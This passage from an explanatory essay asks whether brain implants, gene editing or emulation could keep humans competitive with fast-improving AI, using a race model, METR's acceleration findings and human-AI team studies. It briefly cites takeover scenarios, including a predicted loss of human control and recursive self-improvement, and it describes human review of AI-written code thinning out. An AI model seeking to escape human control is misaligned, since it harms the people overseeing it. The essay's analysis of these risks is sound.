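At a resolution of a tenth of a millimetre, each cubic millimetre of brain contains 1,000 separate points, so the whole brain contains over a billion. In principle, that is more than enough for the LessWrong sequence's proposals. But each point in the cortex would contain dozens of neurons, whose signals would blur together. Reading individual neurons would require much finer resolution or some way for the proteins to label each cell.

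The proteins would probably have to come from gene therapy, although the company has not said so. Core Memory reported that no existing gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and that making enough for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Before Merge announced its plans, Neurotech Reports wrote that companies in this field still had to prove that the added genes stay active, that a given dose has a predictable effect, and that the ultrasound equipment works reliably outside the laboratory that built it.

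The sequence's author doubts that the method will be precise enough, because molecules drift in all directions and ultrasound is distorted as it crosses the skull and other layers. Merge's first device might avoid the skull by sitting on the membrane around the brain. The author thinks the full technology is at least ten years away even with a lot of help from AI, and 30 without it. Alex Blania, one of Merge's founders, also expects it to take many years. Investors have put $252 million into Merge, which will pay for research that could settle some of these questions.

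Science Corporation, led by Neuralink co-founder Max Hodak, wants to make the connections with living cells. It puts lab-grown neurons into tiny wells on a chip, which a surgeon places on the surface of the brain. The neurons grow fibres into the cortex and form synapses with the cells there. The company has modified the neurons to respond to light, so the chip can activate them with tiny lamps. It can also record their firing with electrodes. One neuron can form thousands of synapses, so each cell on the chip could reach far more of the brain than a metal electrode does. Synapses would also carry some of the chemical signalling that Benson-Tilsen worries electrodes would lose.

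The sequence's author considers this close to the right technology but says it has only about 1,000 channels so far. More fundamentally, the author warns that neurons grafted onto the brain's surface would probably just cause seizures, and that cultured tissue will not integrate as it would in a developing brain. The company would have to rule out both problems and show that surgeons can safely remove the chip after its cells have grown into the brain.

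Investors take both companies seriously. *Neurotech Notables #56* (2026) put Science Corporation's reported valuation at $1.5 billion and Merge's at $850 million, compared with $9 billion for Neuralink. But money won't remove every delay. In *Max Hodak* (Nuwer, 2026), Hodak said that even terminally ill patients can wait years for a treatment after there is clear evidence that it is worth trying. A healthy volunteer for brain surgery would have a much weaker case for taking the risk.

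### If it were easy, would it have evolved?

Intelligence is useful, so if a simple change could greatly increase it, we might expect that change to have evolved already. This objection is called Algernon's law, after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story whose enhanced intelligence fades. Benson-Tilsen argues that if evolution could have made a change to the human brain but didn't, the change probably didn't help people leave more descendants. On this view, an easy increase in intelligence must come with some disadvantage.

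The argument is strongest against devices that adjust something the brain already controls, such as how readily certain neurons fire, because mutations could have made the same adjustment. It might help explain why memory stimulation did so little for patients whose memories were already good. It is weaker against adding wires, because mutations could not have put metal in the brain.

Some of the old disadvantages have also disappeared. A second brain's worth of tissue would need about another 20 watts, or 400 kilocalories a day. That could have been disastrous during a famine, but today a large sandwich would supply it. An implant added in adulthood also avoids the problem of fitting a larger head through the birth canal. And people may want abilities that evolution would not have favoured, such as proving theorems, because they do little to help people have more descendants.

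These exceptions make large gains possible, but they don't show that any particular device would produce them. Some disadvantages may apply to artificial connections as much as to natural ones. For example, if linking distant regions more tightly makes seizures more likely, a wire would carry that risk just as an axon would.

### Genes and emulation

Benson-Tilsen himself prefers changing genes. People differ in intelligence partly for genetic reasons, so scientists can look for variants that are more common among people with high test scores, without first working out how the brain thinks. His estimates of what this could achieve are guesses, and he calls the figures in his summary table "made-up numbers".

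For adults, he guesses that editing genes in brain cells could add at most 30 to 45 IQ points, or two to three standard deviations. Many cells would not receive the edits, the editing tools can damage DNA, and some of the genes matter mainly while the brain is developing.

He expects more from choosing or editing an embryo's genes. Current genetic scores explain about 12% of the variation in IQ, so a person's score correlates with their IQ at √0.12, or about 0.35. Rounding this down to a third, he calculates that raising the score by 10 SDs would raise expected IQ by 3.3 SDs, or 50 points. The calculation assumes that the effects of thousands of variants keep adding up far beyond any combination that has occurred in a person. The gain is also less than half of the 7 SDs above average that he wants.

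The method isn't ready because scientists can't yet reliably give an edited cell's DNA the chemical markings an embryo needs to develop normally. Even if the method worked today, the children would not reach adulthood until the mid-2040s. An implant, by contrast, could in principle help someone who is already an expert.

In whole-brain emulation, scientists would scan a brain in enough detail to simulate it on a computer, where it could run faster, use more hardware and make copies of itself. The gain has no obvious limit, but nobody can say how long emulation would take to develop. Benson-Tilsen points out that researchers understand little about processes in neurons that last more than about five seconds, and learning and sustained thought may depend on these processes. A simulation that got them wrong might not think properly, or might develop different values from the person scanned.

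Partial success might also help AI more than it helps people. *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'* (Shulman, 2023) notes that learning the algorithms of the cortex could let engineers build brain-inspired AI before they could emulate any particular person. Discovering the learning rule needed for simulated neurons could do the same, so the LessWrong author doesn't want anyone who finds it to publish it.

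## How would an enhanced human compare with AI, and for how long?

Anyone who gains a faster or larger mind from an implant will have to compete with the AI of that time, not today's. AI already outperforms the best people in some kinds of work, while experts still match or beat it in others.

### Where AI stands in late 2026

Mathematics has changed the most. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that researchers and AI systems resolved 32 of the top 100 in about six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, resolved the most famous of the 100, the Riemann hypothesis, on 20 November 2026.

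AI also proves theorems cheaply. In October OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of these as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and estimates very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. The model failed on more than 90% of the list, but human mathematicians had not solved those problems either. A person whose implant made them as good as today's best mathematicians would therefore still be behind AI at proving theorems.

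In ordinary paid work, human professionals are still ahead of AI. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Claude Fable 5.2 met that standard on 41.3% of projects, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored only 2.5%.

Forecasting is close to a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals in the 2026 contest still beat every bot individually, but in September 2026 a bot won the site's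 open tournament for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

A forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company thinks AI generally has worse judgment than people because it lacks the tacit knowledge that comes from living. But he wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week, which is 80 times as fast if he works 40 hours a week.

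People may also be better at choosing what to work on. In CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'*, a mathematician with 45 years' experience cited compressed sensing, the mathematics that lets MRI machines build an image from far fewer scans. Inventing it required asking the right questions, and he believes today's AI would not have known how to ask them.

Physical work is harder to compare. Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a robotics test, up from 27.6% for the previous version, but the test took place in a simulation.

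### Brains and computers

AI systems have several physical advantages that an implant would not give a person. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second, while light in an optical fibre travels more than a million times faster. A neuron rarely fires more than a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip takes over a billion steps. The brain makes up for much of this by using billions of neurons at once. Wires between brain regions would carry signals faster, but the neurons at each end would still be as slow. AI developers can buy speed more directly. For example, Anthropic sells a mode of Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price.

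A trained AI model is a file, so its owner can run as many copies as the available chips allow. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.2 coordinated hundreds of subordinate agents, and sometimes more than a thousand. The world's capacity to run such agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A factory could make thousands of identical implants, but each would require surgery. The implants would not transfer one person's skills to another, so training another enhanced surgeon or physicist would still take years.

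Developers can also restore an AI system to an earlier state. Forecasting companies wipe a bot's memory, give it only the information available before some past event, and ask it to predict the outcome. They can then change its instructions and repeat the test. A human forecaster who already knows who won an election can't be tested on it this way.

Changing an AI system is easier for the same reason. Its developers can adjust any of the numbers in the model, test the result, and go back to the old version if the new one is worse. Fable 5.1 scored 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index, and Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. Surgeons cannot save a copy of a patient's brain before operating, and removing an implant does not undo the damage or the learning that came with it.

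The brain's clearest advantage is energy use. A single leading AI chip uses around 1,000 watts, as much as 50 brains, and large models need many chips. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the power capacity of the world's AI hardware on a par with New York State's peak demand, roughly 30 billion watts, or enough for 1.5 billion brains. But AI companies can build more power stations to run more chips, whereas a brain can't think harder by drawing more power.

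### How long would a lead last?

Suppose that we could measure people and AI on the same scale, and that a boost puts someone *L* points above the best AI. AI improves by *a* points a year and enhanced people improve by *h*, through better software, new devices or practice. After *t* years the lead is *L* − (*a* − *h*) × *t*. It reaches zero when:

*t* = *L* ÷ (*a* − *h*)

The closest thing to such a scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since then. Non-reasoning models had improved by 6 points a year. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026.

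People have not been scored on this index, so nobody knows how many points an unaided person would get or how many an implant would add. The leads in the table are invented, but the table is still useful for converting a lead into time. A 14-point lead equals one year of AI progress.

| Starting lead | AI gains 14 a year, people 0 | AI gains 28, people 0 | AI gains 14, people 7 | AI gains 28, people 7 |
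|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 6 months | 3 months | 1 year | 4 months |
| 14 points | 1 year | 6 months | 2 years | 8 months |
| 28 points | 2 years | 1 year | 4 years | 16 months |
| 56 points | 4 years | 2 years | 8 years | 32 months |

Even the 56-point lead, which is larger than the gap between GPT-4 and Fable 5, lasts only four years if people stop improving after the initial boost. Steady improvement makes the lead last much longer at AI's current pace, but it also makes the lead more sensitive to a change in that pace. If people gain 7 points a year, doubling AI's rate from 14 to 28 points a year triples the speed at which AI catches up, from 7 points a year to 21.

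The doubled rate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying internal data. It concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the figure was 1.9 times on Anthropic's own version of the index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in the research.

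The industry as a whole may not have sped up as much. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that including models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. Epoch's trend would then rise to nearly 20 points a year, and a 14-point lead would last almost nine months. The index may also exaggerate progress because it favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, so outsiders cannot examine it. A rate of 28 points a year is therefore plausible, but it has not been measured.

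If *h* equals *a*, the enhanced person stays *L* points ahead indefinitely, and if *h* is larger, the lead grows. The lead can also last forever if AI progress slows enough. Suppose AI gains 14 points in the first year, 7 in the second, 3.5 in the third and so on. Its total gain would never exceed 28 points, so it would never catch a person who started 30 points ahead, even if that person never improved again.

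Kitamura assumes the opposite, that AI's capacity grows exponentially while people enhanced only by a machine reach a ceiling. AI then overtakes them however high the ceiling is, and doubling the ceiling delays this only by the time AI takes to double. If AI doubled every year, a device that made people a thousand times as capable would keep them ahead for about ten years longer than no device. But Kitamura did not measure AI's growth or the human ceiling, so the model gives no date.

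All of this applies only to someone who starts ahead of AI. A small boost might put a top forecaster clearly above the bots. In mathematics, *L* is negative for everyone alive, so a boost would first have to close the gap with AI.

### "A few weeks or months"

In the best-known short estimate, a LessWrong comment from March 2023, Shulman said the enhancements on offer would not let people keep up with an AI with human-level general intelligence for more than a few weeks or months. Shulman was replying to the post *We have to Upgrade*, which predicted such an AI in three to four years and a loss of human control two or three years after that. Because upgrading human minds was expected to take about 15 years, *We have to Upgrade* called for faster work on brain-computer interfaces and for holding on to control for longer. Shulman expected AI research to improve the machines rapidly while brains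 stayed much the same, until a person joined to an AI was in effect just an AI.

Shulman did not give a calculation for his estimate of "weeks or months", but it can be checked against the race model. At Epoch's trend of 14 points a year, AI erases a 3.5-point lead in three months. To erase a 14-point lead in the same time, AI would have to gain 56 points a year, which is four times Epoch's trend and twice the doubled rate. The estimate is therefore right if the boost is small or if AI is improving several times faster than it is now.

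Shulman also had the second condition in mind, because he was describing a time when AI can do AI research. That had only partly happened by October 2026. Infobae reported that Anthropic's researchers still used their models mostly as assistants, though METR saw signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a naive extrapolation puts us less than a year from full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. If that happens, a lead that would last a year at today's pace could easily shrink to months.

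### The mechanical horse

In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare enhancing humans to trying to build a cyborg horse in 1908 that could compete with Ford's new Model T. They accept that a horse with enough machinery could in principle match the fastest racing car. But they argue that engineers would build the racing car long before the horse that could match it, even if they had started on the horse twenty years before the first mass-market car.

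Yudkowsky and Soares argue that advanced AI is likely to come first, because developers can build and train it without understanding the brain, whereas engineers who want to load knowledge into a person have to learn how that person's brain stores it. They compare this to replacing the horse. Ford's engineers did not need to know how a horse's muscles worked, but anyone fitting an engine to a horse would need to know that and much more, because the machinery would have to work with the animal's bones, heart and nerves. They add that whatever an implant lets someone do, an AI could do on a far larger scale. If a person could run ten computers by thought, an AI might run a million, ten thousand times faster.

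The comparison is persuasive about general ability but less so about particular tasks. A horse could cross ground where a Model T would get stuck, and a slightly better horse would have kept that advantage for a while. The best human forecasters may now be in a similar position relative to AI. The comparison also leaves out that people, unlike horses, can decide whether to build the more capable machines. Yudkowsky and Soares want them to stop building more capable AI. They also support human enhancement, but say it is no substitute for stopping.

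### Could AI speed up enhancement?

AI is already accelerating AI research, so it could also accelerate research on the brain. In the race model, this extends a person's lead only if it adds more points a year to the human rate than to AI's. Someone with a 14-point lead who gains 7 points a year against AI's 14 stays ahead for two years. If AI doubles both rates, to 14 and 28, the lead lasts one year. For the lead to last more than two years, AI would have to more than triple the human rate while only doubling its own.

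There are some reasons to expect large gains. Decoders are software, so engineers can install better ones in an existing implant without another operation. AI can also help design proteins, which Merge Labs needs for its ultrasound interface. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, a version of its model with fewer restrictions, scored 85.1% on a test of designing new proteins that bind to a target.

But someone still has to test the proteins in cells, then in animals and finally in people. AI developers can try an idea by running a program, while brain researchers have to wait for tissue to heal, scar or learn. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that physics ultimately needs experiments to choose between theories, and that other experimental sciences depend on experiments even more. One reply to *We have to Upgrade* called the speed difference between silicon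 and "wet carbon" the main bottleneck.

The LessWrong author's shortest estimate for Merge's full technology is ten years, assuming a lot of help from AI. Even that would be too late for a race, because at Epoch's rate AI would gain 140 points in that time, nearly four times the gap between GPT-4 and Fable 5.

A much more capable AI might do better at enhancing people. Shulman thought that advanced AI could quickly develop whole-brain emulation, which could take people much further than an interface. But that AI would already have overtaken the people it was helping, and Shulman warned against letting an AI read and write to human brains unless people already had good reason to trust it.

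### Surgery and trials take years

Faster research wouldn't shorten the time it takes to test a device. A project might need six years of research and then six years of trials, which is how long Paradromics will follow its first long-term patient. If AI made the research ten times faster, the project would take 6.6 years instead of 12. Infinitely fast research would save only another seven months. In 6.6 years, AI would gain 92 points at the current rate and 185 at the doubled rate. The designers would have to aim that far above the AI available when they started just to match AI when the device was ready.

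The only longer estimate of testing time in this debate is a guess by a commenter on *We have to Upgrade*. The commenter wrote that even with a device that already made chimpanzees much smarter, adapting it, getting ethical approval and testing it on people would probably take 15 years. Since no such device or convincing design for one existed, the commenter gave the post's 15-year forecast almost no chance. With radical breakthroughs and a different attitude to medical risk, the commenter could imagine upgrades in 30 years, mostly in futures where superintelligence had arrived first and had not killed everyone.

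Governments could shorten the trials. If they believed enhancement was urgent, they might let informed volunteers accept risks that regulators normally forbid, and researchers could test several designs at once. This would save years of paperwork and waiting, but a one-year trial still could not show whether an implant works after five years, or how a brain that has come to rely on the implant copes when the implant fails.

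Delay matters less once the implant is in place, because software updates can improve it. Supporters could therefore hope that progress, though slow until the first good device, would be much faster afterward. But software cannot add electrodes, so the updates would eventually reach the limits of the hardware. The owner would then need another operation, while an AI developer could move the model to newer chips.

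### If AI progress stopped or slowed

The arguments from Shulman and from Yudkowsky and Soares both assume that AI continues to improve. If it stopped, someone 14 points behind who gained 2 points a year would catch up in seven years. A slowdown would help less. Suppose AI's rate of improvement fell back to 6 points a year, as it was for models without reasoning. Someone who was 14 points ahead but had stopped improving would keep the lead for two years and four months. Someone who was behind and gaining only 2 points a year would fall further back.

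There is little sign of AI progress levelling off by itself. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle that would stop progress in the next 12 months, though METR had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times. Forecasts of a plateau in the 2030s are even harder to test.

A deliberate halt is possible, but companies have not stopped yet. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) noted that he did so while METR was at Anthropic and finding that the company's progress had roughly doubled.

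One commenter on *We have to Upgrade* had started a neuroscience PhD to work on enhancement, then left it for machine learning. By then the commenter thought large enhancements were 50 to 75 years away, partly because universities obstructed research aimed at improving healthy people. The commenter wanted to delay AI by about 20 years and thought the same effort would do more to extend that delay than to bring enhancement closer.

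A pause in AI progress would also have to last for people to stay ahead. Suppose people and AI are level when it begins, and people gain 2 points a year for ten years while AI gains none. People would then be 20 points ahead. If AI then resumed gaining 14 points a year and people continued at 2, AI would catch up in 20 months.

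## Does a human joined to an AI still add anything?

The argument for merging depends on an enhanced person being able to use AI as well as compete with it. Its premise is that a human with an AI should be at least as capable as the AI alone. But anyone who has the AI can also run it without the human, so whether the person adds anything depends on their marginal contribution, which is the team's performance minus the AI's alone. This can be negative even when the AI helps the person a lot, meaning that the team performs much better than the person would alone.

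*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people had to spot fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right 55% of the time, and the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People who saw the AI's prediction before deciding were right 69% of the time, which was 14 percentage points better than people alone but four points worse than the AI alone.

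The loss came from cases where people overruled the AI. When a question has only two possible answers, overruling the AI either corrects a wrong answer or spoils a right one. Someone who overruled the AI on 20 of 100 reviews, and was right on eight of them, would correct eight answers and spoil 12, a net loss of four.

People could have added a lot, because the AI was wrong about 27 of every 100 reviews. If people's mistakes had been unrelated to the AI's, they would have judged 55% of those 27 correctly, or about 15. A team that always picked the correct answer when the person and the AI disagreed would have scored about 88%.

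The same researchers also ran the experiment with pictures of birds. The AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%, 17 points more than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

As AI improves, its mistakes become rarer and harder to spot. Suppose a person's advice is better than the AI's in one case out of 1,000. The person recognises such cases 90% of the time, but also mistakes 1% of the others for them. They would then make about 11 bad corrections for every good one. Human and machine judgements can also go wrong together when both rely on the same literature, data or conventional assumptions, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out.

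### Fifty years of chess in twenty-five

Chess has the longest record of people and computers playing as teams. After losing to Deep Blue in 1997, Kasparov started advanced chess, in which both players could consult a computer. Some of the world's best players competed this way in León, Spain, between 1998 and 2002.

In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Kasparov, quoted in *Garry Kasparov on the role of computers in the future of chess*, said that teams of people and machines dominated even the strongest computers. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop.

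The winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers and four chess programs. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), they beat a Russian grandmaster and his highly rated colleague by 2.5 to 1.5 in the final. Their own ratings were 1685 and 1398, and some of their opponents were about 1,000 points stronger. The rating system predicts the weaker player's share of the points from the gap *d* between the two ratings:

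expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d* ÷ 400))

A player rated 1,000 points lower should score about one point in every 317 games, so Cramton and Stephen clearly did not win by knowing more about chess. Kasparov credited their skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions. But the final was close, and running several programs at once may have given them an advantage that had little to do with coaching.

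Even in those years, the size of the human contribution depended on the measure used. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later program, Stockfish 4, to grade 850 performances by freestyle teams and 849 by computers from 2005 to 2008. Teams took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often they chose the same move as Stockfish, but slightly fewer than half when ranked by the average size of their errors.

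The human contribution lasted longest in correspondence chess, where players have days to think about a move and may use any program they like. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes the decline of that contribution in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. In 2017, 20 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, he beat the Russian champion with a move that programs had overlooked because at first it seemed to lose a piece. Edwards had the idea and his computer confirmed it. He writes that a new generation of programs using neural networks then changed everything.

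Edwards's own championship, played from 2020 to 2022, suggests that the human adds little. *32nd ICCF WC statistics* counts 119 draws in 136 games. One player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, and without that player's games there were 116 draws in 120. Edwards won the title on a tie-break with two wins and 14 draws, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. During the next final, a contributor to the forum thread *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023) said it would not be surprising if the only win came from someone miscopying the engine's move.

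Edwards still thinks he contributed something. *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American* describes a game in which he spent nearly 40 moves forcing his opponent to advance a pawn one square, a plan he believed no computer would find. The game was a draw. In American Chess Magazine's *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), he said his strength was combining human reasoning with computing power, but he also advised keeping human prejudice out of the choice of opening. In *A 30 month tournament*, about an earlier championship, Fischer argued that the same hobbyists kept succeeding, so success had to take more than copying moves.

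The draws don't show how much people still understand about chess that programs don't. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, even the best ideas can't improve on the results of two nearly perfect players. Drug design and company strategy have no such limit, so human ideas might keep improving results there for longer.

### Deciding and creating

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for the same pattern across many other tasks. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

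| Experiments | Team compared with the better of human and AI |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Deciding between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something open-ended | +0.19 |
| AI better than the human | −0.54 |
| Human better than the AI | +0.46 |

When the AI is better than the human, the human-AI team is compared with the AI alone, so −0.54 is the average effect of adding the person. The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between creative and decision tasks probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative work a person can supply the idea while the AI fills in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

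These experiments are dated, since most of them used AI from before chatbots became common. The losses may also have been fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) noted that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss.

The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Their paper, *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 results included a test of the AI alone, and leaving out unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the job, but that finding is exploratory. The analysis accepts only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so it includes little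 evidence on the newest models. If those models are better than people at more tasks, the earlier results suggest that human involvement will do more harm.

People might do better with practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical study gave people one session, about 30 tasks and no information on whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. When the AI explained its answers but people got no feedback, teams did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.3 standard deviations better. None of the studies varied feedback within an experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the result, and the gain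 could be due to chance.

Correspondence chess suggests that practice has limits. Its players stopped winning even after years of learning when to overrule their programs, with feedback from every game.

### Cyborg periods

*Cyborg Periods*, a 2023 post based mostly on the ideas of the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, proposes that each field can pass through three stages. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI, which helps them a little at most. In the cyborg period, humans and AI have different strengths, and teams of the two outperform either alone. In the AI period, the human contribution is "negligible to negative". Fields reach these stages at different times, and some may skip the cyborg period or never leave it.

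The post put chess and Go in the AI period, programming and visual art in the cyborg period, and leading a company in the human period. Chess spent about 25 years in the cyborg period, counting from Deep Blue's victory to the arrival of the new programs. The model doesn't predict how long another field will take, but it implies that even a short cyborg period could matter a great deal, because human-AI teams would have more power than people ever had and could use it to influence what comes next.

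One reader of *Cyborg Periods* objected that a team can never be worse than its AI, because the human could always play the move the engine suggests. That is true if the human has enough self-restraint, but a human who always defers to the engine contributes nothing. Another reader proposed a more practical test, which is to ask how a $1,000 project budget should be split between people and AI. The reader guessed that in chess, spending the money on more hardware would now improve play more than a top human could. By this test, people can drop out of a field while they still have something to add, because spending the same money on computing adds more.

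### Who checks the work in 2026?

In theoretical computer science, some people have already moved from having ideas to checking them. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for the minimum spanning tree problem, which asks for the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Researchers had been looking for such an algorithm for decades. Scott Aaronson reported in his blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the three credited the main ideas entirely to an AI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and that their own work was to verify, simplify and clarify those ideas.

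Other papers on spanning trees that month divided the work between researchers and AI differently. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) includes two theorems based on ideas the researchers developed in discussion with GPT-6 Astra. They then checked that everything was correct and original. *Improved (Minimum) Spanning Tree Construction in the HYBRID Model* (2026) reports using AI only for help with the writing.

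In Kulveit's model, finding the algorithm seems to belong to the AI period, while producing the paper still seems to belong to the cyborg period. Simplifying a proof makes it more useful to readers, and verifying it can expose errors or give other people a reason to rely on it. Software can also check proofs written in a formal language, so verification may not need people for long. Nobody published a version that the AI had finished alone, so we can't calculate how much Khanna, Putterman and Song added.

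A larger study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI, measured by pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer. That number rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

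Reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests, which roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while human reviewers continued to approve about half without commenting.

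Despite this, the company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes. Human review may have been adding little, or AI review may have compensated for the loss. The damage may also not have shown up yet, since He and colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects and do not assess how easy the code will be to maintain. Developers still decided what to build, and the study had no group in which AI worked without them.

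*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found the same trend in public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and typically a smaller share of those that did. Among the most automated contributors, the rate was below 30%. The gap between ordinary AI-written changes and other changes disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so some of it reflects who submitted the code.

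*AutoAnalysis* was itself produced by people working with AI. AI agents worked through 15,495 records, chose the 420 papers and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues chose the study's question and wrote the rules in advance, including what would count as evidence. They looked at very little of the evidence themselves, checking 30 papers at each stage in what they call a sanity check. They also had a different AI model audit the work.

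### What an implant would change

A faster interface would let a person give more instructions and check more results, which would increase their effect on the team without turning a harmful effect into a helpful one. In the hotel experiment, including people reduced the team's correct answers by four per 100 reviews. If an implant let them judge 1,000 reviews in the same time, the team would lose 40. In the bird experiment, the same implant would raise people's contribution from 17 extra correct answers to 170.

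An implant could still keep people useful for longer in fields where they add a little. Suppose an hour of an expert's time costs $100 but adds only $50 to a project's value, so nobody would pay for it. If an implant let the expert do the same work in 20 minutes, the work would cost about $33 and be worth paying for, at least until an AI could make the same improvement for less.

The time saved is likely to be much smaller than that because, as Amdahl's law implies, faster communication doesn't shorten the time a reviewer spends understanding the work. At the company He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers could already approve code quickly, so a device that let them do it by thought would not have given them more to say about the code.

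Better judgement would help more than speed. If the person in the example who overruled the AI 20 times were right 11 times instead of eight, they would gain two correct answers overall instead of losing four. No device has been shown to improve judgement in this way, and Berger and colleagues' results suggest trying feedback first, which doesn't require surgery.

The paralysed man who can silently give Grok orders gains a great deal from his implant, even if Grok would carry out each task just as well for someone else. He contributes by deciding what he wants done, and none of these experiments measured that.

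### Goals, private knowledge and accountability

The best reply to this evidence is that a performance score can measure success only once someone has decided what success is. In the hotel experiment, the researchers chose the goal, which was to spot fake reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues limit their conclusion to the performance that researchers chose to measure. They add that it makes sense to compare human-AI teams with people alone when law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or when an AI's values differ from ours.

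A human joined to an AI could still contribute knowledge and preferences that the AI lacks. For example, an AI may be far better than a couple at fitting 120 wedding guests around 15 tables, but only the couple know which cousins aren't speaking and whether they would rather please their parents or their friends. Without that information, the AI might produce a plan that seats everyone but doesn't suit the couple.

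Much of what we call setting goals, however, is choosing means. A manager who picks the next feature for an app is usually predicting what customers will like, and an AI might predict it better. If she also wants the app to be safe for children, even at the expense of profit, she is expressing a preference, and no accuracy score could show that the AI's choice was better. Nielsen (2025), in *When Humans Add Negative Value*, recommends that people leave much of the execution to AI and move up to agency and strategic management. Strategy involves a lot of prediction, so that role may not be safe for long. Choosing what is worth having is a more lasting role. A commenter on *Cyborg Periods* accepted that people's preferences would remain valuable even in the AI period, but was unsure whether a field where people supplied only preferences should still count as being in a cyborg period.

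Private knowledge is a less lasting advantage, because people can pass it on. Once the couple have told the AI about the cousins, it no longer needs them for that information. After that, they are useful only when circumstances change or when they need to see a draft to discover what they want.

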